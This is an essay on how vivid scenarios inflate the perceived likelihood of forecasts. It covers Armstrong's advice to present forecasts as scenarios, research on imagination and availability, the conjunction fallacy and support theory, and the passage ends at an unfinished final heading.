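# How vivid scenarios make forecasts seem more likely

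## Gregory and Duran's advice to present forecasts as scenarios

People who picture a future event in detail tend to judge it more likely, whether or not the picture is accurate. Forecasters have treated this effect both as a bias that distorts estimates and as a way to get decision makers to take a forecast seriously. The effect is also relevant to a dispute over *AI 2027*, a detailed story about AI development that a group of forecasters published in 2025.

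A *forecast* states what will happen or how probable it is. A *scenario* is a story about how the future unfolds, told as a sequence of connected events. Suppose a traveller knows that her airline loses about one suitcase in two hundred. That figure is a forecast. The night before she flies, she imagines a scenario in which the carousel stops, the hall empties, the clerk shrugs, and she attends a wedding the next day in the clothes she travelled in. By morning, the chance of losing her suitcase feels more like one in ten. This is now her *perceived likelihood*, the probability a person assigns to an event, which may differ from the probability the evidence supports. She has learned nothing new about the airline, so the whole increase is *likelihood inflation*, a rise in perceived likelihood that comes from imagining or reading a scenario rather than from new evidence. If she had read that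 baggage handlers at her connecting airport were on strike, some of the rise would have been reasonable.

### Forecasts that people do not want to hear

In 2001 the psychologists W. Larry Gregory and Anne Duran published "Scenarios and Acceptance of Forecasts", a chapter in *Principles of Forecasting*, a handbook edited by J. Scott Armstrong of the Wharton School. The handbook's forty contributors condensed research on forecasting into conditional rules, and more than 120 outside experts reviewed the work. Many of the rules are about making forecasts more accurate, but Gregory and Duran wrote about the next step, when somebody has to accept the forecast and act on it. Knowledge at Wharton's *Ice Hockey, Homicide and the Principles of Forecasting* lists "gaining acceptance" as a separate part of the handbook from evaluating methods and assessing uncertainty.

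In *Standards and Practices for Forecasting*, the handbook's closing checklist of 139 principles, Armstrong (2001) writes that decision makers often ignore unpleasant or unexpected forecasts, even when their lives are at risk. His example is E. J. Baker's 1979 reanalysis of four studies of responses to hurricane warnings, which he cites for the finding that warnings sometimes have little effect on what people do. Armstrong adds that a warning works only if people believe it and are able to respond. A scenario can help people believe a warning, but it doesn't help those who are unable to respond, such as a household without a car.

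People also resist forecasts that don't involve threats to life. Armstrong cites a 1979 study in which hospital administrators ignored independent forecasts of their bed needs if they disliked the numbers. Nobody had agreed beforehand on how to use the forecasts.

Armstrong's principle 15.5 is "Present forecasts as scenarios", and he supports it with Gregory and Duran's review. He says its purpose is to prepare decision makers for undesirable outcomes, so that they make better use of the forecast. He recommends it only when a forecast is surprising or unfavourable. The forecaster should then ask decision makers to describe how they would act in the situation the forecast implies.

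Armstrong grades the evidence for the principle as "some empirical support", which falls in the middle of a scale running from speculation and common sense up to strong empirical support. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Global Warming*, counted only 31 strongly supported principles in a list that had by then grown to 140. Önkal, Sayım and Gönül (2013), in *Scenarios as channels of forecast advice*, still found that researchers had paid little attention to scenarios as a way of communicating forecasts. The support Armstrong claims is for people accepting a forecast more readily after reading a scenario, which doesn't show that they go on to make better decisions.

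### Five features of an effective scenario

Two years earlier, Armstrong (1999) had explained how to write such a scenario in *Forecasting for Environmental Decision Making*. He listed five features, drawn from psychological research. An invented example shows how they fit together. A forecaster tells a coastal town council that there is a 30 percent chance of a storm surge topping the sea wall within ten years, and the council moves on to the next item. At the following meeting, she presents the forecast as a scenario.

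Armstrong's first feature is concrete examples, so the scenario describes water coming over the wall beside the fish market on a Thursday in October, instead of the "significant inundation" a report would mention. Armstrong cites a 1983 study about firefighters' preference for risk, in which concrete examples were more effective than statistical results. He also infers from another experiment that a single historical event, such as the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, may influence politicians more than a generalisation from many cases.

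Next, the events should be representative of what one might expect. The councillors have seen the road by the harbour flood before, so it floods again in the story. Of the five pieces of advice, only this one relates to whether the story is probable, and only loosely. A story can closely match people's expectations and still be improbable, because every added event is one more thing that has to happen. People who overlook this commit the *conjunction fallacy*, judging a combination of events more probable than one of its parts.

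The scenario should also link its events by cause. Salt water stops the pumps, so the ring road floods, and so the ambulances cannot reach the care home. An unordered list of the same damage would leave the councillors to find the connections themselves.

The remaining two features are that decision makers should imagine themselves in the situation and then describe how they acted. The forecaster tells the councillors, for example, that they are in the emergency meeting at two in the morning. Armstrong's reasoning is more about behaviour than belief. He cites work by Anthony Greenwald and colleagues on getting more people to vote by asking them whether they expect to, and a 1982 experiment on cable television subscriptions that Gregory ran with Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter. On this account, a councillor who has said aloud that she ordered the evacuation early is more likely to actually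 order it early. This effect differs from likelihood inflation because it could occur even if her estimate of the chance of a surge didn't change.

The past tense in the last instruction is deliberate. Armstrong defines a scenario as "a story about what happened in the future" and explains that the past tense adds realism and helps win the decision maker's commitment to a course of action. A sentence such as "The pumps failed" also leaves out expressions of uncertainty like "might" or "in three cases out of ten", and a councillor who remembers the story is unlikely to remember a probability with it.

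### The same effect as a bias

One section earlier in the checklist, Armstrong treats the same effect as a source of error. Principle 14.7 covers *prediction intervals*, ranges that should contain the true value with a stated probability such as 95 percent. Armstrong advises anyone estimating such a range to list the possible outcomes and assess the likelihood of each, partly because people rate an outcome as more probable after merely thinking about it. He rates the support as strong and credits six studies that Hal Arkes describes in the handbook's chapter on overconfidence. By his ratings, this warning has better evidence than the recommendation to present forecasts as scenarios.

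The two principles do not flatly contradict each other, because they concern different people. Principle 14.7 is for the forecaster, who should not dwell on a single outcome while judging its probability. Principle 15.5 is for the audience, who receive the finished estimate. But this division is hard to maintain in practice. A councillor who has just heard about the fish market will form her own estimate and use it when she votes on the sea wall budget, so the advice to forecasters seems to apply to her as well.

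The natural compromise is to give the audience several scenarios, as planners commonly do. *The Scenario Culture* (Wheatcroft, Wynn and colleagues, 2019) reports a usual maximum of three to five, and says that the scenarios in a good set should, among other things, differ clearly from one another and challenge the conventional view. Several scenarios may even persuade better than one, because people with opposing views can more easily reject a single scenario, according to advice passed on in Maven's Notebook's *Considering the role of individual cognition when using scenarios* (2023).

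Armstrong notes under principle 2.1, however, that when forecasters list more outcomes, their probabilities often add up to more than 100 percent. A second and third scenario may therefore make the second and third outcomes seem more likely without making the first seem less likely. Forcing the total back to 100 percent would fix the arithmetic if the scenarios covered every possibility, but Wheatcroft and colleagues point out that such a set is often difficult to design. The scenario most likely to be left out is a calm decade in which the sea wall holds, because it makes a poor story.

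Armstrong has better evidence for another safeguard, principle 14.6, in which one member of a group argues that the forecast is wrong while the others defend it. Arkes found support for this procedure in 16 studies, although it reduces overconfidence without eliminating it.

### The defence that a scenario is not a forecast

Armstrong wrote in 1999 that scenarios are likely to make people overestimate the probability of an event. He advised forecasters to tell their audience that a scenario's function is "not to forecast but to decide how to use forecasts". The probability comes from the forecast, and the scenario helps people work out how they would respond to the event.

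This is a good answer for part of what a scenario does. The councillors can discover that nobody has a key to the pumping station, which is useful to know whether the chance of a surge is 3 percent or 30. Much of scenario planning also asks what would follow if certain assumptions held. OTexts' *Scenario forecasting*, a textbook account, says that each scenario-based forecast may have a low probability.

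Armstrong weakens this defence in his next sentence, where he writes that people should take unfavourable forecasts more seriously because the event will seem more likely. This makes the overestimate part of how the method works, rather than a side effect for the forecaster to correct. If the disclaimer fully succeeded in keeping the councillors' estimate of the chance unchanged, this benefit would disappear. Armstrong could have argued only that scenarios help people rehearse their responses, which doesn't require them to overestimate the chance.

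Audiences may not heed such disclaimers. Armstrong himself later complained in a 2013 opinion piece for The Washington Times that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) admits its scenarios are not forecasts, "yet they are used as such". Armstrong, Green and Soon (2011) had already told a committee of the US Congress, in *Research on Forecasting for the Manmade Global Warming Alarm*, that scenarios are not a valid forecasting method, citing Gregory and Duran. In *Scientific Forecasts, Not Scenarios, For Climate Policy*, Armstrong compared the persuasiveness of a well-made scenario to that of a well-crafted novel or film. His wider attack on climate projections is a separate matter, which the climate scientist Gavin (2007) rejected in *Green and Armstrong's scientific forecast* on the site RealClimate. But if readers treat the IPCC's scenarios as forecasts despite the disclaimer,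 a forecaster who follows principle 15.5 can expect the same. Jamais Cascio, a futurist, has similarly found that some audiences take an example future to be the "real prediction" even after he has presented it as an example. Both accounts are practitioners' impressions, Armstrong's from a polemic, and neither man offers experimental evidence.

William Briggs, who published Armstrong's essay on his website, disagreed with him. Briggs argued that scenarios are forecasts too, because every forecast depends on some conditions. If a scenario's conditions are met, he said, people should judge what it claims will follow as a prediction, and calling it a scenario doesn't excuse it if it is wrong. This seems right about how one event in a story leads to the next. For example, a scenario in which salt water stops the pumps predicts that the pumps will fail if salt water reaches them. But Briggs's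 argument doesn't address how probable the opening event is, which is the probability readers are most likely to overestimate.

Putting a probability on the scenario would at least give readers something to check their impressions against, but scenario planners have never agreed on whether to do this. *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (Millett, 2009) describes a long-standing view that scenarios should represent possible futures and carry no probabilities. Some planners argue that managers should treat all the scenarios as equally likely. The opposing view is that planners can and should attach probabilities as explicit statements of judgement. Armstrong's method has an advantage here because his scenario comes after a forecast, so the forecaster already has a number to print beside it. The defence that scenarios help people use forecasts doesn't apply when an audience gets a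 story without a separate forecast.

### Persuading people by inflating a probability

The ethical objection is that likelihood inflation works equally well for true and false forecasts. The councillors would find the fish market scenario just as vivid if the real chance of a surge were one in a thousand. A forecaster who relies on the effect decides how worried the audience ought to be, then makes them that worried without giving them better grounds for it. Armstrong makes a similar complaint in his own chapter, writing that forecasts are sometimes used to motivate people when plans should be used for that. Yet a few pages later he suggests that asking citizens how they would react to a new rubbish disposal plan might change their behaviour and so improve the plan's chances, provided they like it, which would use the scenario to help sell a policy.

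Presenting a forecast as a scenario may offset a bias the audience already has. According to Armstrong, people dislike hearing that their homes may be destroyed and revise the forecast to make it less threatening. If they underestimate the danger as a result, a scenario that raises their estimate may leave them closer to the truth than a number alone would.

Whether a scenario brings someone's belief closer to the forecast depends on how far away the belief was and how much the scenario raises it. If the forecast is 30 percent and a sceptical councillor believes 10 percent, a scenario that adds 15 points brings her to 25, which is closer to the forecast. Any increase of less than 40 points, twice the original gap, would leave her closer than she began, while a larger one would leave her estimate too high by more than it was originally too low. Her colleague already accepts the 30 percent,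 so the same 15 points take him to 45, and any increase makes his estimate less accurate. The forecaster presents the same scenario to both and rarely knows who has discounted the forecast or by how much.

Overreacting to a forecast can also do harm. In 1977, farmers in Washington State's Yakima Valley took expensive measures after a forecast of extreme drought that rested on an ill-advised subjective adjustment. The drought never came, and the farmers sued the government and lost. The case didn't involve a scenario, but a forecaster who persuades people to believe any warning also takes on responsibility for the consequences if it is wrong.

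Armstrong lists other ways to overcome neglect, which weakens the reply. Forecasters can win agreement on the method before anyone sees the result. He supports this advice with research on organisations and a laboratory experiment, and grades it about as highly as the advice on scenarios. Forecasters can also have decision makers commit in advance to what they will do at each level of the forecast, the step missing in the case of the hospital beds, although he rests that advice on common sense alone. Neither method requires anyone to believe that an event is more probable than it is. The case for using a scenario to offset neglect depends on how much the scenario inflates the perceived probability, and Armstrong gives no figure for that.

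## How imagining an event raises its perceived likelihood

Psychologists had measured likelihood inflation for two decades before Gregory and Duran recommended using it. In a typical experiment, researchers ask some people to imagine an event and give others a different event to imagine or an unrelated task. They then ask everyone how likely the first event is. Nobody receives new information about that event, so any difference between the groups must come from the imagining.

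### The first experiments

For *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 undergraduates shortly before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning gave him a better chance than those who imagined Ford winning did. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for the college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season bowl game, but the effect didn't appear in predictions of the team's record for the season. Because Carroll compared groups that imagined opposing outcomes, the results don't show how far either group's expectations moved from where they started.

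Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) found that people in the laboratory who imagined winning a contest or being arrested for a crime came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. They then ran a field study with 79 homeowners who could later subscribe to cable television. Some homeowners heard plain information about the service, while others imagined themselves using it and enjoying its benefits. About 20 percent of the first group subscribed, compared with about 47 percent of the second.

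The gap of 27 percentage points is large, but it comes from only 79 homeowners. If the two groups were about equal in size, a 95 percent confidence interval for the gap runs from roughly 7 to 47 points. The study also measured purchases, not probabilities, so it is better evidence that imagining an event changes behaviour than that it makes the event seem more likely.

Repeatedly imagining an event strengthens the effect, at least for events that stir some emotion. In *Get Real*, Szpunar and Schacter (2013) had 30 students list familiar people, places and objects, then combined these at random into prompts. A student might have to imagine an unpleasant event involving a particular friend and a mobile phone at Fenway Park. Each student imagined 90 such events, divided equally among positive, negative and neutral ones. The next day they imagined half of the events three more times, then went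 through all 90 again and rated each one's plausibility on a five-point scale.

For negative events, the extra repetitions raised the average rating from 2.27 to 2.77, and for positive events from 2.47 to 2.81. Neutral events rose from 2.66 to 2.79, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The emotional events started out less plausible to the students than the neutral ones, and repetition brought them level. The researchers asked the students to rate plausibility instead of probability because such specific events might all have received probabilities close to zero. A half-point rise on this scale therefore can't be converted into percentage points.

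### Ease of imagining, and assuming the event is true

Carroll explained his results by *availability*, a rule of thumb that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had described in 1973. Someone judging how likely an event is without statistics tries to recall examples of it or think of a way it could happen. If this is easy, she concludes that the event is likely. The rule usually works because common events come to mind more easily than rare ones. But imagining an event also makes it easier to bring to mind. A councillor who spent ten minutes last week picturing the flooded fish market can picture it again at once when the council discusses the sea wall. She doesn't allow for the effect of last week's meeting, so she judges a flood to be more likely than she otherwise would.

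If ease matters, trying and failing to imagine an event should make it seem less likely. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985), in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, tested this prediction with descriptions of a disease. Imagining the symptoms made people think they were more likely to catch it when the symptoms were easy to picture, such as headaches and muscle aches, but less likely when they were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. So if the forecaster asks the councillors to imagine a fault in the pumps' control software and none of them can picture it, they may end up thinking a flood is less likely than they did before.

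Ease may be only part of the explanation. In Szpunar and Schacter's experiment, students whose plausibility ratings for emotional events rose most also tended to report larger increases in how easily the events came to mind (a correlation of 0.42), how detailed they were (0.38) and how emotionally arousing they were (0.59). With 30 students, these correlations are too imprecise to show which factor matters most, and they don't establish that any of these factors caused the ratings to rise.

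Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed the experiments and proposed a different process. To imagine or explain an event, a person temporarily assumes that it is true and asks how well it accounts for the evidence she has. While she holds the assumption, it affects how she sees the problem, what further information she looks for and how she interprets it. Suppose the councillor has to explain why the sea wall failed. She recalls that it is eighty years old, that it has cracks and that storms have been getting worse. These facts fit a failure well, so she becomes more confident that the wall will fail. She hasn't asked how well they fit a wall that holds, although most old, cracked walls get through most decades.

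On this account, any task that makes people treat a hypothesis as true should make it seem more likely, even if the task involves no imagery. A 1977 experiment by Lee Ross and colleagues fits this. Participants read case histories of psychiatric patients and wrote explanations of why a patient might later do something, such as commit suicide or contribute to the Peace Corps. Although they knew the event was hypothetical, they afterwards thought the patient more likely to do it.

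The two accounts overlap, since both imply that people are thinking mainly of evidence for the imagined event when they estimate its likelihood. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) reports a result that counts against the simplest version of availability, in which people judge by whatever facts they remember. Hirt and Markman gave 548 students statistics about two fictional school football teams. Some students then explained why one team had won narrowly, and then why the same team had won convincingly. These students later remembered facts that favoured that team, but their predictions for the game were no different from those of students who had explained nothing. Hirt and Markman concluded that a second explanation frees people from the assumption they made for the first. They still give ease a role, but they mean the ease of constructing ways an outcome could come about, rather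 than the ease of recalling facts.

Scenarios usually contain both a picture of the outcome and reasons why it happened, and it would help to know how much each adds to the outcome's perceived likelihood. Carroll found that students who also explained the event they had imagined gave much the same estimates as students who only imagined it. Levi and Pryor (1987) studied the contrast between imagining outcomes and imagining reasons in *Use of the availability heuristic in probability estimates of future events*. The distinction matters in practice because a reader can check a reason, such as whether salt water really would stop the pumps, but can't check a picture of the flooded market.

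### Whether vivid writing has the same effect

In all of these experiments, the participants had to imagine the event or write an explanation of it. A person who reads a colourful scenario may do neither, so the results don't show that vivid writing alone makes an event seem more likely.

Many psychologists once assumed that vividness makes a message more persuasive. In 1980, Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross argued that concrete, emotional and easily pictured information influences people more than dry information does. Two years later, Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the experiments in *Stalking the Elusive "Vividness" Effect* and found little evidence that vivid wording by itself persuades people more. Kisielius and Sternthal (1986), in *Examining the Vividness Controversy*, agreed that vividness often makes no difference to people's attitudes, and added that it sometimes makes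 them less favourable. They proposed that vivid material brings more related thoughts to mind, which may help or hurt the message. For example, the fish market scenario might remind one councillor of a flood in her childhood and another of the last consultant, whose predicted flood never came.

*Beyond the Obvious*, a later paper on imagery and decision making, cites several experiments from 1977 to 1986 as showing that vivid information carries disproportionate weight in people's judgements. The disagreement may come partly from differences in what researchers measured. Studies of persuasion mostly ask whether people's attitudes changed, but someone can come to believe a flood is more likely without becoming more supportive of a proposed flood wall. Finding no effect on persuasion therefore doesn't rule out an effect on perceived likelihood.

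Still, the evidence that imagining an event raises its perceived likelihood is stronger than the evidence that vivid wording does. Of Armstrong's five features, asking decision makers to picture themselves in the situation is closest to what participants did in the successful experiments. Asking the councillors to imagine the emergency meeting will probably raise the forecast's perceived likelihood more than describing the fish market more vividly.

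### Scenarios as aids to forecasts and decisions

Planners often supply both an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario, hoping to make people aware of how uncertain the future is. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal tested this in *When providing best-case and worst-case scenarios can be detrimental* (2019). They asked 68 business students to forecast demand for six phones and tablets from graphs of the previous 20 weeks. About a third of the students saw only the graphs. The others also read two short scenarios for each product. For one phone, the first scenario described good reviews that might slightly increase sales, and the second described a dispute with a supplier that might reduce them.

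The researchers had generated every graph by adding random variation to a constant demand of 125 units, so 125 was always the best forecast. Students without scenarios missed it by 16.9 units on average, compared with 24.3 for those with mildly worded scenarios and 23.4 for those with strongly worded ones. A commercial forecasting program missed by 10.7. The scenarios also didn't make the students less overconfident. Of 408 estimates of how much demand varied, only six were too high.

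The students seem to have used whichever scenario matched the latest point on the graph and ignored the other. People who extend a graph by eye already give too much weight to the last point. In the less variable series, for every 10 units the latest week was above average, forecasts rose by about 11 units without scenarios and about 15 with them. A random rise in sales, together with a story about good reviews, looked like the start of a trend. Yet the students who received scenarios rated them as useful for forecasting, with averages above 4 out of 5.

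The students also had to divide a fixed production capacity among the six products. Those without scenarios did better on both expected sales and the share of demand they could meet. When the researchers replaced each student's forecast with the program's, the groups no longer differed significantly, which suggests that the scenarios led to worse production plans by making the forecasts worse.

This experiment counts against the idea that two opposing stories cancel each other out, but it doesn't show that scenarios always harm forecasts. Its scenarios had no connection with the artificial sales figures, whereas a real dispute with a supplier would be a reason to expect lower sales. In another study, Schnaars and Topol (1987) gave people optimistic, pessimistic and middle scenarios, which made them more confident in their forecasts but no more accurate. Newby-Clark and colleagues (2000) found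 that people predicting how long a task would take concentrated on optimistic scenarios and disregarded pessimistic ones.

Scenarios seem more useful for choosing a policy than for estimating a number. In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) asked participants to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery under great uncertainty. Everyone used a decision support tool that presented the future either as scenarios or as forecasts. Both groups explored the options in similar ways, but the scenario group more often chose robust strategies, which performed well across the full range of uncertainties. The researchers attribute this largely to the scenario group paying more attention to the worst cases.

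This is evidence that scenarios can change decisions as well as beliefs, which the support for Armstrong's principle did not establish. Whether the decisions were better depends on how likely the worst cases were. A robust strategy may give up some of the catch in ordinary years to avoid a collapse, which is worthwhile if a collapse is a serious possibility. If participants chose it because reading about a collapse had made one seem more likely than it was, they may have given up too much of the catch.

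Pairing the imagined event with facts may reduce this danger. MCAB Lab's *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks* describes research by Alyssa Sinclair and colleagues, who reported in 2021 that combining facts with imagined consequences improved people's perception of pandemic risks. In a related study, imagining a personalised scenario raised the perceived risk of viral transmission only in older adults. The same exercise can evidently affect people differently, which is a problem for a forecaster who presents one scenario to a whole council.

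*Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) addresses the opposite error, in which planners fail to consider extreme outcomes at all. In a common form of scenario planning called Intuitive Logics, participants link the causes affecting an issue and then give the most extreme outcomes that are still "plausible". Planners use this word because they expect it to stretch people's thinking further than "probable" would. In a simulated exercise about either further coronavirus waves or the UK housing market, Derbyshire and colleagues asked participants for extreme values that were "probable", "plausible" or "surprising". Participants gave similar values for the first two words and more extreme ones for "surprising", so the researchers propose asking for surprising outcomes.

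This change takes little effort and widens the range of outcomes that people consider, but more extreme values aren't necessarily more accurate. The last stage of the method also turns the outcomes into narrative scenarios. Participants who have written a detailed story about a surprising outcome may then start to think it likely, and because the method avoids probabilities, they have no figure to check that impression against.

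### Explaining a different outcome

The best-known remedy for this bias is to have people explain why an event happened and then explain why the opposite happened. In several earlier experiments, this reduced the bias. Hirt and Markman asked whether the alternative people explain has to be the opposite outcome.

In one study, 307 students read about a successful and an unsuccessful firefighter and judged whether a taste for risk goes with success in the job. The information favored no particular answer. Students who first explained why risk-takers succeed estimated a correlation of 0.65 between risk-taking and success, while those who explained why risk-takers fail estimated −0.17. Students who explained nothing estimated 0.32. When students explained two different relationships, their estimates were about the same as those of students who explained nothing, even if the second relationship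 was that risk and success are unrelated.

Their third study used a real event, the 1993 race in the eastern division of baseball's National League, which had seven teams. During the first half of the season, 115 people who followed baseball read scouting reports on every team. Most then explained how the Montreal Expos had won the division, as if the season were over, and some then did the same for another team. Everyone estimated the chance that the Expos would finish first.

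| What participants explained | Average estimate for the Expos |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.9% |
| An Expos win | 68.6% |
| An Expos win, then a Cardinals win | 45.3% |
| An Expos win, then a Cubs win | 51.4% |
| An Expos win, then a win by a team of their choice | 45.1% |
| An Expos win, then a Marlins win | 64.5% |

Among people who knew baseball, writing one explanation for an Expos win raised the estimated likelihood of that win by almost 23 percentage points, although those who knew most about the sport tended to give lower estimates after writing it. Also explaining a win by the Cardinals, the Cubs or a team of the participant's choice removed most or all of the increase.

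Explaining a win by the Florida Marlins, a new team that participants expected to finish last in its first season, did not reduce the bias towards the first outcome. Hirt and Markman suggest that people who can explain a second outcome realise that the result is less predictable than they thought, and start considering further possibilities. People who struggle to explain it conclude that the first outcome has no serious alternatives. A forecaster who wants to correct for the fish market scenario therefore needs an alternative that the councillors find believable, such as a decade in which the sea wall holds rather than one in which the sea level falls.

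The remedy also leaves any initial error uncorrected. Participants who explained nothing gave the Expos a 46 percent chance of winning, yet on average they ranked the Philadelphia Phillies slightly higher. Even if they gave the Phillies only the same chance, 8 percent would remain for the other five teams, four of which they considered fairly plausible winners. Asking about a single team may have been enough to raise estimates of its chances too high, and the second explanation only brought people back to that level.

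Craig Anderson found in 1983 that beliefs people form by explaining something can last at least a week. Participants in these studies gave their estimates soon after writing their explanations, so the studies don't show whether the correction lasts as long.

Finally, Hirt and Markman's participants had to write the second explanation themselves, whereas Goodwin and colleagues' students only read their opposing scenarios and seem to have ignored the one that didn't fit the graph. The tasks differed in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive. But a forecaster who gives the council a second story, in which the wall holds, may not have done enough, because the councillors would probably need to work out for themselves why it held.

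## Why a more detailed story is less probable but can seem more so

Adding an event to a story can never make the whole story more probable. This is the *conjunction rule*, and it follows from the formula for the probability that two events both happen:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) ≤ P(A)

The second factor, the chance of B if A happens, is at most 1, so the product can't be larger than P(A). If a storm surge has a 30 percent chance of topping the sea wall, and the pumps would then fail half the time, the chance of both is 15 percent. Even if the pumps were certain to fail, the chance of both would be only 30 percent.

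A long story can be improbable even when each step is likely. Suppose a scenario has ten steps, each 80 percent likely given that the earlier ones have happened. Each step seems fairly likely, but the chance of all ten happening is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 percent. The chance of even the first three happening is only about 50 percent. If each step were 95 percent likely, the chance of all ten would be about 60 percent.

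### Linda, and the forecasters in Istanbul

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, found that people often judge a more detailed description to be more probable. They described Linda, an outspoken 31-year-old philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second answer can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85 percent chose it.

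The researchers proposed that people judged how well each answer matched the description of Linda, and that mentioning feminism improved the match. When the researchers described her only as a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone followed the rule.

Besides the Linda problem, which is about a stranger's job, Tversky and Kahneman also tested forecasts. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at the Second International Congress on Forecasting in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts from industry, universities or research institutes, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would completely suspend relations that same year. Everyone chose from nine categories,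 from less than 0.01 percent to 50 percent or more.

The average estimate was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for the invasion and suspension together. These are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers. The longer story therefore seemed more than three times as likely, although any year with both an invasion and a suspension is also a year with a suspension.

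Both figures are below 1 percent, so someone who ignores all risks that small would ignore both. But for a disaster as serious as a superpower crisis, a threefold difference could matter a good deal to anyone deciding how much to spend on preventing it.

Each forecaster in Istanbul saw only one version, so none of them contradicted himself. Tversky and Kahneman call a discrepancy between groups a conjunction error, and keep the term conjunction fallacy for people who rank the combination higher when they see both options. The two averages can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which was wrong. The first group may have guessed too low because they hadn't thought of Poland, while the scenario reminded the second group of a real danger. Neither event happened in 1983, but that is very weak evidence against an estimate of 0.47 percent.

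### What a cause adds to a story

An invasion of Poland gives the two governments a reason to break off relations. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it natural to estimate how likely the break would be if the invasion happened, and that probability is fairly high. On this account, the forecasters started from the high estimate and lowered it to allow for the chance that there would be no invasion, but not by enough.

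A simpler problem supports the idea that the causal link matters. The researchers told 115 students about a man picked at random from a health survey and asked whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. Of these students, 58 percent wrongly chose the second option. In another version, given to 90 students, the man over 55 was a different man from the survey, so his age couldn't help explain the heart attack. Only 29 percent of them made the error.

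Adding a motive has the same effect. In one problem, students ranked possible findings of a police investigation into a businessman by how likely they were. On average, they ranked "Mr. P. killed one of his employees" as less likely than the same sentence with a motive added, that he did it to stop the employee talking to the police. The first version covers every motive, including revenge and self-defence, so it must be at least as probable.

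Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive or cause raises the judged probability most reliably when it is fairly likely, explains the event well, and doesn't come to mind until someone mentions it. Forecasters in Istanbul also gave a 30 percent fall in American oil consumption a 0.22 percent chance, and the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices a 0.36 percent chance. This gap is smaller than the one for Poland, perhaps because anyone who imagines such a fall already thinks of prices without a reminder.

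Length alone seems to matter less. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2019), Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim collected nearly 3,000 judgements from 390 people about if-then rules that a computer had learned from data. People weakly preferred longer rules in two of the four subject areas and showed no general preference for shorter ones.

Armstrong's advice to link a scenario's events by cause therefore relies on the same mechanism that seems to have misled the forecasters in Istanbul. The town councillors may find "salt water stopped the pumps, so the ring road flooded" more likely than "the ring road flooded", especially if none of them had thought about the pumps. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they warn against relying mainly on them to judge probability, partly because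 scenarios bias people towards outcomes that come about through one sequence of likely steps. It is easy to tell a single, orderly story in which the new sea wall opens on schedule. A delay could come from a strike, a lawsuit, a wet spring or a bankrupt contractor, each unlikely, and no single story covers them all.

### Unpacking an event

Listing those causes of delay would make a delay seem more likely. This is *unpacking*, describing an event by the specific ways it could happen. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, built a theory of probability judgement around it. They propose that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. A person weighs the support for a hypothesis H, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it, against the support for the alternative A:

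judged probability of H = support for H ÷ (support for H + support for A)

Suppose a councillor finds 2 units of support for "the town floods" and 8 for "the town stays dry". She judges the probability of a flood to be 2 ÷ 10, or 20 percent. A forecaster then asks her about a flood "from a storm surge, a burst riverbank, blocked drains or any other cause". She thinks of evidence for each cause, which raises the support for a flood to 4 and her estimate to 4 ÷ 12, or 33 percent. Listing the ways the town could stay dry would lower her estimate again.

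Tversky and Koehler tested whether the effect arises because people take the list as a hint from the researcher that these causes deserve attention. They asked people to take the last digit of their own telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. The researcher hadn't chosen the digit, so it couldn't be a hint, but the estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100 percent.

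Unpacking joins possibilities with "or", whereas a scenario joins events with "and". Listing the possible causes of a flood shouldn't change its probability, because a flood from any of those causes is the same event as a flood. A flood that begins with a surge beside the fish market is a narrower event, so its probability should be lower. People's estimates tend to go up in both cases.

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), his book on the accuracy of political experts, the psychologist Philip Tetlock tested how unpacking affects forecasts. In his scenario exercises, experts broke several possible futures, only one of which could happen, into more specific possibilities. The probabilities they gave added up to more than one.

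The experts most affected were those Tetlock calls foxes, who draw on many ideas and doubt their own theories, rather than hedgehogs, who fit events into one big idea. Foxes were otherwise the better forecasters. Collins's *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* reports that when a result surprised them, foxes changed their beliefs by about 59 percent of the amount that probability theory prescribes, compared with 19 percent for hedgehogs. In its summary of Tetlock's book, the investment research firm CXO Advisory lists probabilities that add up to more than one as the danger of being open-minded. A plausible reason is that foxes find some merit in each story and raise each estimate in turn, while hedgehogs dismiss the stories that don't suit their theory, which keeps their totals closer to one even if they favour the wrong outcome.

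Training can address this without making people less open-minded. In a later forecasting tournament, the scenario training encouraged participants to imagine new futures but warned them against assigning probabilities that add up to more than one to mutually exclusive outcomes.

### Likelihood inflation without the fallacy

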